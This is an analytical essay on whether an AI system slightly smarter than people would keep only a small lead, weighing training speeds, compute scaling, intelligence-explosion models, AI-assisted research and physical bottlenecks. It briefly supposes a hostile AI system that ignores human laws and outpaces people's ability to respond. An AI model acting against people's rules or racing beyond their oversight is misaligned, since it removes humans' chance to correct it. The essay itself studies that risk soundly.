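The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical tasks but about twice as good at social ones. Herrmann's group concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which give them access to all the knowledge in their culture.

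The experiment does not show that human reasoning is otherwise like a chimpanzee's. The children were toddlers, while many of the apes were much older, and people's reasoning improves for many years after the age of two. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because the experimenters belonged to their species. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap between apes and people to better individual thinking.

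Yudkowsky takes seriously the reply from culture, that if our ancestors crossed a threshold once by learning to accumulate knowledge, further gains in intelligence need not bring anything comparable. He gives several answers. A chimpanzee that could receive other chimpanzees' skills directly would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture depends on a capable brain. People may also be barely across the threshold, since they cannot copy a skill from one mind to another as machines could. And the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if the main benefit came from crossing a threshold long before.

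These answers are good reasons to expect that much better minds, or much better ways of sharing knowledge, could have large effects. They are weaker reasons to expect this of a system that is only slightly more intelligent and has no large advantage in sharing knowledge. People can study such a system's results and use many of them, which apes could not do with human books and tools. If apes had been able to, the gap between them and people would have been much smaller.

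### Beyond the human range

In studies of careers, more ability continues to help up to about the top 1 in 10,000 people, which is some reason to expect that a little more would help too. This is weak evidence about a system far more intelligent than any human, because the relationship may level off or steepen beyond the range studied.

The small physical differences between human brains don't show that the next improvement will be easy, either. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that share a design but have very different top speeds. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon, while inventing a rocket car might take two centuries. Likewise, much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations, and the brightest people may have fewer of them. If so, the studies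 of gifted children would measure the benefit of fewer harmful mutations, which could be much larger or smaller than the benefit of a better design.

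## Training time and how long a slight lead stays slight

The fourth premise is that the gap between the system and people stays small long enough for people to respond. Those who doubt this often point to how quickly programs have learned board games. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It began by placing stones at random. After three hours it played like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it beat that version 100–0 in a match.

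After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games they played. A program that wins 97 per cent of its games has only about a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 in a row, so AlphaGo Zero was probably more than 600 Elo points ahead. The two had been level at 36 hours, so it gained those points in a day and a half. A player who is 5 per cent stronger than another leads by about 8 points, which AlphaGo Zero gained every half an hour at this pace.

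Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess, and passed Stockfish after four hours. It then improved much more slowly. After another five hours of training, it was only about 52 points ahead of Stockfish in their match.

### Hours for one run, decades for a field

Earlier chess programs had taken forty years to go from weak amateur to champion, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Alex Bernstein's 1957 program could play a full game on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Between 1957 and 2019 chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points took about two and a half months.

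The forty years of computer chess include all the time spent inventing methods, as well as a long wait for faster computers, whereas AlphaZero's four hours were the length of a single training run. By the time that run began, researchers had invented the search methods and neural networks that AlphaZero used, and engineers had built the chips. The run was also short because DeepMind used so much hardware. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games, and one chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

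Premise 4 depends on how long developers take to replace one system with a better one, including research, training and testing. DeepMind's Go project shows how short that time can be when the methods are new and there is plenty of money. DeepMind rated the program that beat the European champion in October 2015 at 3,144, and the best version of AlphaGo Zero, two years later, at 5,185. That is a gain of about 85 points a month, or 8 points every three days. Ratings from games between programs may exaggerate the gain against people. People did the research behind these improvements, so very fast progress does not require an AI that designs its own successor.

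### The price of a rating point

Chess programs improved steadily over the decades only because their computing power grew much faster than their ratings. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. A doubling of computing power is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so in chess it brings

rating gain = 242 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 73 points

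expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−73/400)) ≈ 0.60

A program with twice the computing power of an otherwise equal rival therefore scores about 60 per cent. To be 5 per cent stronger than the rival, it needs only about 8 per cent more computing power. The figure of 242 is a correlation, and some of it may reflect software that improved alongside the hardware. But the Deep Blue team estimated a similar figure, 200 points, when it planned the machine that would play Kasparov.

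Experiments show the same pattern. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Ten times as much training added about 500 rating points until play was nearly perfect, and a program trained twice as much as its opponent won roughly two games in three. Strength rose smoothly, without sudden jumps that might have marked a key insight. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that ratings also rose with the logarithm of computing power in Connect Four and Pentago.

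Jones points out that a much simpler game would give the same two wins in three. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones says this may be a coincidence, but it suggests why each equal gain takes more computing power than the last, because each further draw is less likely to beat the best one so far.

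Outside games, Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree and predictions of protein shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. David Thorstad cites these linear gains from exponential increases in computing power as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow as computing power grows more slowly.

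The philosopher Toby Ord thinks calling progress in chess linear is confusing. As he explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a constant yearly gain in points means that strength grows exponentially. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, chess programs became about 24 per cent stronger each year. That answers the claim about chess and Go but not the one about weather, since nobody measures temperature errors on a logarithmic scale.

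These computing requirements affect premise 4 in two ways. A leader cannot pull far ahead without multiplying its resources, but a rival can cancel a 5 per cent lead in chess with 8 per cent more computing power. Jones found that a rival can even catch up without more training, since a Hex program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it searched about 15 times as many positions during the game. A slight lead of this kind is easy to lose, unless the leader's extra intelligence also helps it to make the next improvement.

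### Naam's square root

In 2014 Ramez Naam argued that the extra intelligence would help too little. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could solve a design problem twice as hard. The mind it designed would then be about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, but only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

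Gwern replies that the AI could just copy itself, which would give it a successor exactly as intelligent at little cost. The arithmetic also has an inconsistency. By the same rule, the team could have designed only a mind as intelligent as the team, yet Naam supposes that it designed one twice as intelligent. His second post avoids this by starting with designers of intelligence 1 who can create an AI of intelligence 2. Under the square rule, each system then designs a successor with

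successor's intelligence = √(4 × designer's intelligence)

This gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, levelling off at 4. Each successor improves on its designer, but by less than the one before. Naam reported that almost any rule in which difficulty grows faster than intelligence has this effect.

Under the square rule, if the first AI is 5 per cent more intelligent than its makers, its successors can never be more than about 10 per cent more intelligent than those makers. If difficulty only kept pace with intelligence, each system would be 5 per cent more intelligent than the last, and the fifteenth would be more than twice as intelligent as the people who built the first.

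Gwern's stronger reply is that Naam gives every generation the same amount of computing power. If copies of an AI can share the work without loss, the AI of intelligence 2 can design one of intelligence 4 by running two copies of itself. That AI can then design one of intelligence 8 by running four copies. Each doubling requires twice as many copies as the one before, so progress continues as long as somebody supplies the hardware.

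The levelling off also depends on each AI having to design its successor from scratch. If it can keep its own design and only has to improve it, the square rule makes intelligence rise by about the same amount in every period, so a lead of 5 per cent grows to 10, then 15, then 20 per cent. This assumption seems closer to how people build software, since engineers seldom throw away a working design.

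### When gains feed further gains

Recent models of AI progress usually express this feedback as a single equation. If *A* is a system's capability, the speed at which it grows is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before it. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is above 1, each takes less time, and *A* reaches infinity in the equation by a definite date. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

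| *r* | Second doubling | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to gain the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 31 years | 18 days |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 11 years | 22 days |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 26 days |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years | 30 days |

With *r* at 1.5, the equation has capability becoming infinite after 3.4 years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen. The result means only that the equation must stop being true before then.

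Much of the debate about intelligence explosions is over whether *r* is above or below 1. This greatly affects how long a 32-fold gain takes, but has little effect on the time needed for a gain of 5 per cent, which is between 18 and 30 days in every row. How quickly a slight lead grows depends mostly on how fast progress already is. Someone can therefore reject Good's explosion, as Naam did, and still have reason to doubt premise 4.

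### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers build one system after another. Ord's paper for Forethought therefore adds the generation time, the time one AI system takes to help produce its successor. If this time can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. It can still grow faster than exponentially, and Ord regards that as the more likely kind of explosion.

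Progress could reach infinity in a finite time only if generations kept getting shorter. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, imagined in 1985 that artificial researchers might improve the computers they ran on. If they took two years to double the computers' speed, the faster researchers would need one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. They would complete every later doubling before the end of the fourth year. Ord expects real generation times to stop shrinking well before this. Software that surrounds a model can change in seconds, but a better training method takes months, and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades.

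Generation time matters even without an intelligence explosion. If each system is 5 per cent better than its predecessor, a 5 per cent lead over humans passes 50 per cent after eight more generations. That takes four years if a generation lasts six months, and eight weeks if it lasts a week.

Long generations do not guarantee gradual change, because each one may bring a large gain. Ord warns that AI-driven research could make the jumps between releases bigger, which would deprive society of the chance to learn from the systems in between. People might then go from a system they could beat to one with a substantial lead, without ever meeting one that was only 5 per cent ahead.

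### OpenAI's loss record

The most detailed record of recent progress comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the prediction loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast.

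If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model assigns to the right next fragment of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by 17 per cent. A 5 per cent gain took more than two years at the old rate and takes less than four months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In gw's account, the improvements that built up in that time then arrived together. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, part of the acceleration came from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once.

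The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's suspicion, but mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

The old rate is also misleading because it is based on pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement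 learning can have a very large effect. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Capability indices, which do include the later training, also show rapid progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend at 29 points a year, based on a METR graph of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points between two models equals about three weeks of progress.

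Many people attribute the latest acceleration to AI that helps to build AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) casts doubt on this by noting that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. If feedback from AI were the cause, OpenAI's progress on the index should have sped up again, but it had not. Each company may instead have had a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. A single increase in speed raises *k* in the growth equation and is no evidence that *r* is above 1.

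### Whether AI does better research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured more directly whether models can help produce better models. They gave AI systems eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data. The system under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, did the programming. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same limits, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

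Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing power on average 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the models' final solutions rose far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant acceleration. Both results can be true because each extra hour improves the solution only a little towards the end of a 40-hour attempt. A model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may therefore have matched the expert's final solution many hours earlier. Similarly, a chess program can run on half the computing power and lose only 73 points.

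The problems were easier than most real research, because the system could check its progress quickly and accurately. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 5.0 without telling it how they would score its work. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had known the scoring method. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component. The experts did not invent any either, so this result reflects a limit on what the test can measure more than a gap between the models and people.

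Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing model of how AI progress speeds up further AI research. The model measures progress in points on Epoch's index instead of months, and on that scale the leading models' efficiency has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. They found that progress would become self-sustaining if a parameter for the return to researcher quality exceeded about 0.21. The economists who built the model estimate this parameter at between 0.15 and 0.3, a range that includes the threshold. The calculation also assumes a laboratory that spends nothing on human researchers. If people still received a third of the research budget, only values in the upper half of the range would be high enough, and no value in the range would be once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call such results naive extrapolations. Ord's warning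 applies to them too, since rough measurements near a threshold cannot show whether the true value is above or below it.

### How long a lead of 5 per cent would last

The table applies several of these rates to a system that starts 5 per cent ahead of the best people, assuming that people do not improve and each rate stays constant.

| Measure | Pace | Time to gain 5% | Time for a lead to grow from 5% to 50% |
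|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of chess programs, 1957–2019 | 37.6 Elo points a year | 12 weeks | 20 months |
| Strength of DeepMind's Go programs, 2015–2017 | 85 Elo points a month | 3 days | 3 weeks |
| Quality of solutions in TasteVal | doubles in 14.6 months | 1 month | 7.5 months |
| Efficiency of experiments in TasteVal | doubles in 3.0 months | 6 days | 7 weeks |

Each row uses a different scale, so a 5 per cent gain represents a different amount of progress in each. The zero point for solution quality is also partly arbitrary, because it is the score of a weak solution that Jaffe and Sherburn made themselves. Still, a 5 per cent lead would have reached 50 per cent within two years on every row, and within eight months on both current rows. Few governments could write a law and put it into effect in that time. At these rates, premise 4 is false if people stay as they are.

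People can become more capable too, by using AI. If they always have models three months behind the best one, and those models do what their users want, then under exponential growth the gap stays at a constant percentage. At TasteVal's current rates, a three-month delay means a factor of 2 in the efficiency of experiments but only about 15 per cent in the quality of solutions. To keep the gap to 5 per cent, people would need models no more than six days behind for efficiency, or a month behind for quality. If progress accelerates, the same delay produces a wider gap.

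Developers can also choose to wait before they train a successor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. Companies could use reinforcement learning to get more out of the models they already had, as Lorica explains, and could spend the time finding better training methods. The gap could then keep growing during the pause and jump when the pause ended.

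## When the physical world sets the pace

The fifth premise is that results require matter, energy, experiments and time, which intelligence does not supply. However quickly a system improves, it still has to wait for concrete to set and cells to divide. In January 2020 Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. If the designers had worked 5 per cent faster, they would have saved a little over two hours.

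Most of the eleven months was spent on work that nobody could do just by thinking. In the final trial, 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the company then had to wait for some of them to fall ill. It announced the first results after 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. The two-day figure is a little misleading, though, because researchers had spent decades working out how to make vaccines of this type.

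### What people are waiting for

A bottleneck is the input or stage that limits output, so improving anything else helps little. When the bottleneck is cognitive, what's missing is an idea. For example, settling the Jacobian conjecture required only a counterexample, which AI found. A physical bottleneck remains even when everyone knows what to do. A trial of a drug meant to stop cancer from returning has to run for years, because cancers can take years to return.

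Laws and organisations cause other delays. A regulator may need months to read an application, and a company may put off a project until next year's budget. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, a German firm that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that rivals cannot steal the method because it consists of a vast number of small tricks known to different employees, who don't always realise that they use them.

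Many delays have several causes. Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay looks mostly cognitive. Clinical trials are slow both because the body needs time to respond to a drug and because of paperwork, which Amodei thinks adds unnecessary delay.

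Smith quotes two writers who disagree about why such strong AI had changed daily life so little by 2026. Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. Clifford Sosin blames a lack of contact with reality, since a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". Governments could speed things up by changing their rules if Teslo is right, but somebody has to run more experiments if Sosin is.

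The cause of a delay also affects whether it protects people from a hostile system, because such a system could break the law but could not avoid a physical delay. Amodei counts human rules among the limits on AI, but he is describing a system that wants to respect them. A hostile system might ignore the rules for clinical trials, but it would still have to wait to see whether patients' cancers returned.

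### How much of a project is thinking

Suppose that thinking takes a share *s* of a project's time, and that building, testing and waiting take the rest. If the thinking becomes *k* times as fast and nothing else changes, then

speed of the whole project = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program. If thinking takes 20 per cent of a project's time, thinking 5 per cent faster makes the whole project about 1 per cent faster. Thinking instantly makes it only 25 per cent faster. The table gives the speed of the whole project, relative to a starting speed of 1.

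| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 5% faster | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 5.3 | 10 |

Thinking 5 per cent faster saves little time in any row, and would save little even on a project that consisted entirely of thinking. Physical bottlenecks matter much more for a system with a large lead, which could cut the time needed for the third project by 90 per cent but for the first by only 20 per cent.

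The formula measures the gain from faster thinking, but the premise is about better thinking. A more intelligent planner might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. If thinking takes 20 per cent of the time and a better plan cuts the other 80 per cent by 5 per cent, the project becomes about 4 per cent faster, which is four times the gain from thinking 5 per cent faster. The calculation therefore supports premise 5 only to the extent that the waiting time doesn't depend on the planner's decisions.

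### A ceiling on what thinking can add

Konrad Kording, who works on AI and neuroscience, and the economist Ioana Marinescu applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in their Brookings paper of November 2025. They divide production into two parts. Physical production includes everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot, such as surgery and classroom teaching. Intelligence production covers everything that someone could do remotely, which may be a large share of all work, since 60 per cent of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If *P* is physical output and *I* is the output of thinking work, total output is

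*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *τ*, between 0 and 1, measures how important the physical part is. Everything turns on the parameter *ρ*, which measures how easily one part can replace the other. When *ρ* is above zero, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of physical capacity. When *ρ* is below zero, they are complements, like a cook and a recipe. As *I* grows without limit, *I*^*ρ* then shrinks to nothing, and output approaches

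highest possible output = *τ*^(1/*ρ*) × *P*

Beyond that point, the only way to produce more is to add physical capacity. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. For their main scenario they set *τ* at 0.20 and *ρ* at −0.67. The table shows total output when *P* stays at 1 and *I* rises from 1, with *τ* at 0.20. All four values of *ρ* come from their paper.

| *ρ* | 5% more thinking work | 10 times as much | 100 times as much | Unlimited |
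|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.04 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| −0.67 | 1.04 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 1.04 | 6.0 | 33 | about 10 million |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 6.9 | 56 | no limit |

The row for −1 is the same as the project-time formula with thinking as 80 per cent of the work. The economic model extends that formula by adding the possibility that thinking can partly replace physical effort.

The model makes clear what the disagreement is about, but it cannot yet settle it. Nobody has measured *ρ* for the economy as a whole. Kording and Marinescu took their value from studies of how easily American factories replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines resemble the physical part and workers the thinking part. The match is loose, since many factory workers do physical work. Kording and Marinescu chose *τ* to illustrate a possible path for wages. With *ρ* at −0.67, the other weights they tried,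 0.35 and 0.10, give ceilings of about 5 and 31 times the starting output.

Some of the evidence they cite for saturation has other explanations. In a Danish study, workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. A shortage of physical capacity could explain that, but so could weak chatbots or employers who had not yet changed how people worked.

For a system with a slight lead, the value of *ρ* hardly matters, because 5 per cent more thinking work adds about 4 per cent to output in every row. (Thinking work in the model also grows with more or faster copies of an AI, so 5 per cent more of it need not mean a more intelligent system.) A defender of the argument can therefore show that a slight lead has a slight effect on production without relying on a ceiling. The ceiling would matter if premise 4 failed and the lead became large. Even then it might not reassure anyone,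 because a country that got eleven times as much output as its neighbours from the same factories would be far stronger than they were.

The physical part can also grow. The ceiling is a multiple of *P*, so if AI designs a factory that doubles physical output, the ceiling doubles too. Kording and Marinescu expect *P* to grow slowly. Capital used in the American economy grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, whereas the price of AI for a given task was halving about every six months.

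### Amodei's five limits

Amodei's image of an air force with too few planes introduces a list of things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the results of another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
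- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit of information.

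He drew up this list for a system far stronger than one with a 5 per cent lead. He imagines millions of copies of the system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would still have to wait for cells to grow, so would an AI only slightly better than human scientists.

Yet Amodei also argues that better thinking could speed up research considerably. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or faster. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small, poorly funded projects, and some could have been made years earlier.

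These are reasonable grounds for thinking that biology has cognitive bottlenecks as well as physical ones, but they are weaker support for a figure of ten. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and contacts, and it is easy to see in hindsight which old finding was worth another look. The figure also assumes many more researchers, so we can infer little from it about what the existing ones would achieve if they were 5 per cent more intelligent.

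Amodei expects these limits to weaken over time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or build a particle accelerator to collect missing data. The economist who excerpted the essay for Marginal Revolution agreed with much of it but expected slower progress, because he thought human imperfections and existing laws were tighter constraints than Amodei did. They disagree about how long the delays will last, which also bears on premise 4. If a system needs ten years to build what it lacks, people have ten years to notice and respond. They would have much less time in a field such as computer intrusion, where few steps are physical.

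### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

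Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Hall explains that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but checking a prediction about what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI's ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

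The survey relied on self-reports and recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. A longer backlog is also weaker evidence of a physical limit than it seems. Hypotheses are easy to produce, and a laboratory that tests the best 10 of 100 may learn more than one that has only 10 and tests them all. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by the kinds of task that AI may not yet do very well. If so, better AI could remove some of the bottleneck.

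Scientists also use AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Faster reading and writing may not speed up discovery much if other essential tasks remain slow.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, estimates how much scientific output would rise if AI took over all the non-physical parts of research, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results. For the same budget, output would rise 15 to 16 times in computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40 per cent of researchers' time. The project-time formula gives a limit of 2.5 times for those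 three fields, so Anthropic's model presumably allows for savings or changes of method that the formula leaves out. With the AI of 2026 in general use, the model estimates gains of 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

These figures come from a model, not from observed increases. The model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. Still, the gap between the two groups of fields is about what we would expect from premise 5, and it is much wider for AI that does all the thinking than for current AI.

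### Programmers and AI laboratories

Software development has bottlenecks too, even though it needs no laboratory work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same projects, then by the project-time formula, writing code would make up about 36 per cent of the work that leads to a release.

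The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and persuading colleagues to accept it. These delays are mostly cognitive or organisational, so the study is poor evidence that the physical world limits AI. A system that could also review the code and decide what to build might remove much of the delay. It would still have to find users for the software, and writing software faster does not increase the attention people can give it.

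AI laboratories depend on physical equipment as well as programming. O’Shei's *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, the assessment found that the overall pace of progress in capabilities had doubled over a year, while staff informally reported that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. O’Shei explains the gap by pointing out that AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, but researchers still need chips, power and clean data to run it.

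If the work that AI made twelve times as fast had previously taken about 55 per cent of the time, the formula would give a doubling. The two figures are therefore compatible, but this doesn't prove O'Shei right. The staff's estimate was informal, and other things, such as the supply of chips, may also have changed during the year. METR says that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

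The supply of chips and power is also limited. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the International Energy Agency projected data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. The agency said that delays in connecting new sites to the grid were limiting growth, as were shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support.

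In Kording and Marinescu's fastest scenario, the amount of AI doubles every six months, a thousandfold increase in five years. Even if AI's electricity use grew fivefold in that time, chips and software would have to do about 200 times as much with each unit of electricity. Better thinking can lead to more efficient programs and designs, but it cannot by itself make a utility finish a power line sooner.

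### Needing fewer experiments

The main reply to premise 5 is that a better thinker can use scarce inputs more efficiently. Suppose better planning raises the success rate of a laboratory's experiments from 10 to 15 per cent. The laboratory then gets 50 per cent more successes from the same number of experiments, even though its equipment and the time each experiment takes have not changed.

About 10 per cent of drugs that enter human trials eventually reach the market. If better thinking raised that to 15 per cent, patients would get 50 per cent more new drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would still take as many years to test. Better choices get more out of a slow process, but they make a result arrive sooner only if the trials have to follow one another.

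The rise from 10 to 15 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, however. A planner who was 5 per cent better would raise the success rate from 10 to 10.5 per cent, or one extra success in every 200 experiments. A critic of premise 5 who claims a larger gain has to show that a slight lead in intelligence produces a much larger lead in choosing experiments, which is a dispute about premise 2.

Protein design is a real example. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and finding one is an early step in designing many drugs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that its models tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory that wants a 95 per cent chance of at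 least one binder must make 29 designs at a success rate of 10 per cent, 13 at 22 per cent and 7 at 35 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the typical rate comes from other projects, whose targets may have been harder or easier. Laboratories can test many designs at once, so making 7 instead of 29 saves more money than time. The larger saving in time may come from the design work, which used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target, but all the later stages of developing a drug remain.

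Better thinking can also make a trial smaller if it produces a more effective drug. The number of patients researchers need is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from chance. A drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, but one that works 5 per cent better needs only about 9 per cent fewer.

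TasteVal gives a similar example from AI research. If chips are the bottleneck, choosing experiments as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did helps as much as having more than twice as many chips to run them on.

### Simulations, robots and painted lines

A simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaGo Zero could practise so quickly because a computer can follow the rules of Go exactly, without a board or stones. People know the rules of few other subjects so completely, so somebody usually has to do many experiments before a simulation can replace the next one. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on simulations to judge whether its weapons still work, but its scientists can check those simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Hall notes that the data needed to build a good simulation of complex biological experiments are hard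 to get.

Robots could relieve a shortage of manual labour. Smith expects cheap batteries to help AI control large numbers of them, and points out that a data centre the size of a football field could direct a robot the size of an ant. He also suggests recording everything that workers at a rare-earth refinery do, so that AI can propose small improvements and learn from the results. This might replace some of the decades of practice that gave companies like Zeiss their unwritten knowledge. Smith thinks it would depend on AI's ability to handle huge amounts of data quickly, not on its being more intelligent than people.

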